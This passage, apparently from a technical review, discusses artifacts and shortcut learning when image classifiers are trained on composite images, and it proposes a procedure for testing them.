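For classification, elaborate blending is probably not worth much effort if all classes go through the same procedure. For detection, varying the blending makes sense, especially when all the training objects are cut-outs.

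### Traces that people can't see

Many projects judge their composites only by eye. *Semantically-Guided Domain Randomization for Industrial Object Detection in Low-Image-Budget Regimes* (2026) lists mismatched lighting, shadows and colours as likely artifacts of its method. It reports no obvious flaws at normal viewing size, but leaves a comparison of blending methods and a formal test for artifacts to future work.

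A network can detect traces that people miss, so looking at the pictures isn't enough. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) studies networks that distinguish real photographs from those altered by inpainting. Inpainting can leave traces in the generated content, the seam around it, and the rest of the picture. The rest changes slightly because the inpainting model passes the whole photograph through an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it.

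The experiment varied these traces separately.

| Image | Share classified as fake |
|---|---|
| Real photograph passed through the autoencoder only | 91% |
| Ordinary inpainted image | 89% |
| Real content restored in the hole, rebuilt background | 88% |
| Generated content in the hole, original background restored | 11% |

The detectors relied almost entirely on the rebuilt background rather than the generated content or the seam. This shows that a network can learn to recognise an inpainted background from areas far outside the hole. It doesn't show that an object classifier would use the same trace, because these detectors had learned to find fakes.

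If inpainting alters pixels outside the hole it fills, those changes could help a classifier tell composites from original photographs, or reveal the class label if only some classes have inpainted backgrounds. A simple precaution is to copy the original pixels back everywhere outside the hole after inpainting.

### How networks react to altered images

An edit can lower accuracy by adding something misleading to an image, although the drop is usually attributed to the loss of something the network needed. Marcu and Prügel-Bennett (2022), in *On the Effects of Artificial Data Modification*, tested for this by counting how many of the new errors fell in each class. When they cut CIFAR-10 images into a 4 by 4 grid and shuffled the pieces, ordinary networks mistook many of them for trucks. The shuffled pieces create strong horizontal and vertical edges, which are typical of trucks.

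Their data interference index measures how strongly an edit pushes predictions towards one class:

DI = E[c_max / Σ c] · E[c_max].

Here c is the increase in wrong predictions of a given class after the edit, scaled by the number of classes. The sum runs over all classes whose wrong predictions increased, and c_max is the value for the class with the largest average increase. E is the average over five training runs. The index is high when the increase is large and most of the new errors are predictions of one class.

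The table shows the index for CIFAR-10 networks with different training. FMix works like CutMix but pastes irregular shapes instead of rectangles.

| Training | Shuffled pieces | Black rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.82 | 1.25 |
| MixUp | 2.40 | 0.47 |
| CutMix | 0.31 | 2.20 |
| FMix | 0.59 | 0.11 |

For comparison, random noise gave an index of 0.09 for the ordinary network. CutMix made networks much less sensitive to shuffled pieces but not to black rectangles, so training with one artifact doesn't protect a network from others. Removing the truck class didn't solve the problem, because networks retrained on the other nine classes misclassified images with rectangles as boats.

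Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, found a similar effect on ImageNet. When they blacked out 16-by-16-pixel patches, a ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. With a quarter of the image black, most of the new predictions had little to do with the picture, even when the missing patches were unimportant.

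A vision transformer did much better because it can process an image with patches left out, so nothing has to fill the gaps. This offers a way to test a transformer on an object without its background or a paste edge, though the positions of the remaining patches still reveal the object's rough outline.

Training can also reduce the problem. When Jain and colleagues retrained the ResNet on images with half the patches missing at random, its predictions became much more stable. So if a classifier trained on edited images becomes more accurate on objects against black backgrounds, part of the gain may come from familiarity with edited images rather than better recognition of objects.

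The same bias could affect methods that find the object by hiding pixels, such as Decompose-and-Compose, which relies on a sharp rise in loss. If the pattern of hidden pixels causes that rise, the mask may be too large.

A plain surface around the whole object seems to cause much less trouble than scattered black patches. In the study of hard background pairings, Li compared objects on grey with the same objects on eight kinds of scenery. For all 64 combinations of object and background, the average accuracy of the 20 classifiers used to choose the pairings was never more than 1.3 points higher on scenery than on grey. For aeroplanes, it was 51.3 points lower on buildings than on grey, but only 4.2 points lower on clouds.

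Artifacts that confuse an ordinary network aren't necessarily harmful in training, so an existing network's accuracy on altered images is a poor guide to their value as training data. Marcu and Prügel-Bennett found that a network trained on unedited CIFAR-10 images lost 25.6 points of accuracy on FMix images and 12.6 on MixUp images, yet FMix was the better training method. When they mixed pictures of clothing from another dataset into the CIFAR-10 training images, accuracy rose from 94.4% to 95.0% with FMix but fell from 94.2% to 92.3% with MixUp.

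ForAug's own-background composites support this, since mixing them with the originals slightly raised accuracy on ordinary TinyImageNet photographs. Varying the objects' size and position probably helped, so the artifacts may still have lowered accuracy slightly, but by less than this variation raised it.

### When one shortcut replaces another

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built the UrbanCars dataset to study two shortcuts at once. Each image shows a car on a city or country scene, with a second object to its right, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as pickup trucks. In training, the scene and the second object each match the car in 95% of the images, independently of each other. Both mismatch the car in only about 20 of the 8,000 images (0.25%).

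The table shows how many points of accuracy each network loses when one or both cues are misleading. The first column of figures gives the average accuracy when the cues are as common as in training.

| Training | Usual mix | Scene misleading | Second object misleading | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6 | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO, scene labels | 96.0 | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
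| Group DRO, object labels | 95.7 | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO, both labels | 91.6 | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| CutMix | 96.6 | 45.0 | 4.8 | 86.5 |
| Chang and colleagues | 96.8 | 16.0 | −0.4 | 19.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

When Group DRO had labels only for the scene, the network relied less on the scene and more on the second object. With labels only for the second object, it relied less on that object and more on the scene. Despite this displacement, when both cues were misleading, either version was about 13 points more accurate than ordinary training, though still below the 50% expected from guessing.

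CutMix almost tripled the loss from a misleading scene. This supports Roder and Schweighofer's suspicion that heavy augmentation can increase reliance on backgrounds.

Shortcuts can also replace each other during ordinary training. After one epoch, the UrbanCars network's predictions mostly followed the scene. After two epochs, they followed the scene less and the second object more. JTT relies on the mistakes of a first network, so its results depend on how long that network trains. When the first network trained for one epoch, the final network lost 8.1 points from a misleading scene and 13.3 from a misleading object. When it trained for two, the losses were 23.3 and 5.3.

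A full background swap would avoid this particular exchange, because a mask of the car alone excludes the hydrant along with the rest of the scene. Cues on the object itself, like the clothing and equipment that stay with the actors in FAME's video composites, are harder to remove.

ImageNet contains a cue of this kind. Many training photographs of cartons have a Chinese watermark across the middle, but none of those in the validation set do. When Li and colleagues added a similar watermark to every validation image, a ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points.

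They then kept the network's features fixed and retrained its last layer on the original images and various edited ones. The last column of the table shows the background gap on ImageNet-9.

| Training of the last layer | Overall loss from watermark | Gain on cartons from watermark | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.4 | 30 | 5.2 |
| Swapped backgrounds | 25.0 | 36 | 4.7 |
| Added watermarks | 5.8 | 14 | 5.3 |
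| All edits, one last layer | 6.7 | 18 | 5.1 |
| All edits, plain average of several layers | 17.8 | 36 | 4.8 |
| All edits, Last Layer Ensemble | 6.2 | 10 | 3.8 |

Li and colleagues conclude that swapping backgrounds increased reliance on the watermark. Their explanation is plausible, because the watermark lies over the carton and stays with it in every composite. But the evidence is weak, because ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so the rise from 30 to 36 points represents three carton images. Over all classes, the watermark did slightly less damage after the swap. The swap also reduced the background gap by only half a point, so this experiment can't show what happens when composites nearly eliminate background reliance.

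Their own method, Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate last layer for the original images and for each kind of edit. An additional layer, the shift classifier, estimates which edit an image has and weights the other layers' scores accordingly:

s(y) = Σ_d P(d | x) · s_d(y),

where d is a kind of edit, P(d | x) is the estimated probability that image x has it, and s_d(y) is the score for class y from the layer trained on that edit. On UrbanCars, the method lost only 5.9 points when both cues were misleading. On ImageNet, it did better on both the watermark and the background than a single layer trained on all the edits.

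The shift classifier is essential to the ImageNet results, since a plain average of the layers lost 17.8 points from the watermark. But it may make those results look better than they are. The method's training composites and the ImageNet-9 test images both have tiled backgrounds, so the shift classifier could detect the tiling and give more weight to the layer trained on background swaps. A real photograph of a cow on a beach has no tiling, so the layer trained on ordinary photographs might get most of the weight.

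UrbanCars gives some support for this concern, because its test images show ordinary scenes without tiling. Last Layer Ensemble still lost 43.3 points on them when both cues were misleading and the features were fixed, as in the ImageNet experiments. Training the whole network reduced the loss to 5.9 points. The larger loss may also have occurred because the fixed features didn't describe the cars well enough.

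### A test procedure

Four tests can separate most of these problems. Each should compare a network trained on composites with one trained only on photographs.

**Pasting an object back onto its own background**, after filling the hole it left, keeps the object and its scene but adds the artifacts of pasting. If the object returns to its original position, it covers most of the filled area, so the test mainly measures the effect of the seam. Moving the object also exposes the fill, but position can affect accuracy too, so objects need to be in the same positions in the random-background images used for comparison.

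If the network trained on photographs loses accuracy in this test, artifacts also cause some of its errors on other composites. Only the additional accuracy it loses on random backgrounds is evidence that it relies on the background. If the network trained on composites is clearly more accurate in this test than on the untouched photographs, it has probably adapted to the artifacts. Similar accuracy on both suggests that the artifacts matter little.

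The check needs repeating for each new set of images. In Li's study, 18 of the 20 classifiers passed with the first set of photographs but only 14 with the second. Li's rule also counts only the net change in correct answers, so 50 new errors and 50 new correct answers would cancel out. Counting the two separately is safer.

One test is to train a small classifier to predict the label from the object masks alone. It will usually beat guessing, because an object's shape is a legitimate clue to its class. Scaling all the masks to the same size and centring them shows how much of the accuracy came from size and position. If accuracy falls a lot, the composites need more variation in size and position.

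One test is to train a classifier on the filled backgrounds alone, labelling each with the class of the object pasted onto it. If objects and backgrounds are paired at random, the classifier should do no better on new backgrounds than always guessing the most common class. A higher score means that the choice of background depends on the label. A second classifier can try to predict the class of the removed object. It may succeed by using the scenery, so it helps to compare its accuracy across different fills or hole shapes in the same photographs. If one fill or shape makes prediction easier, it probably reveals something about the removed object.

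Another test keeps the objects, scenes and positions the same but uses different infilling or blending in the test images than in the training images. If accuracy stays stable, the network doesn't depend on one particular artifact. If it drops a lot, either the network does depend on one or the new edit is itself confusing. Testing the network trained on photographs helps to tell these apart, because a confusing edit should affect it too.

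If most of the new errors are predictions of a single class, the edit probably resembles something typical of that class, as the shuffled pieces did with trucks. If the errors are spread over many classes, the edit has more likely hidden useful details or made the image unfamiliar. Training with several fills and kinds of blending is sensible when accuracy drops only for the network trained on composites.

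**Tests on unedited photographs** should include objects in both usual and unusual places. If training on composites reduces errors in unusual places without improving accuracy in usual ones, the network probably relies less on backgrounds. If errors caused by misleading backgrounds decrease only on composites, the network may have learned to ignore the background only when it detects an artifact. Lower accuracy in usual places can come from lost context or from a mismatch between the training composites and unedited photographs. The own-background test helps to distinguish these causes, because if artifacts hardly affect either network in that test, they are unlikely to explain a large loss.

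Training on composites can shift a network's reliance from the background to another cue, and detecting this requires another comparison on photographs. Testers can change a suspected cue, for example by adding a watermark or altering an object's texture, while leaving the background alone. If the change causes more errors in the network trained on composites than in the one trained without them, reliance on that cue has grown. The comparison needs enough images of the affected class, and it can find only the cues that testers think to change.
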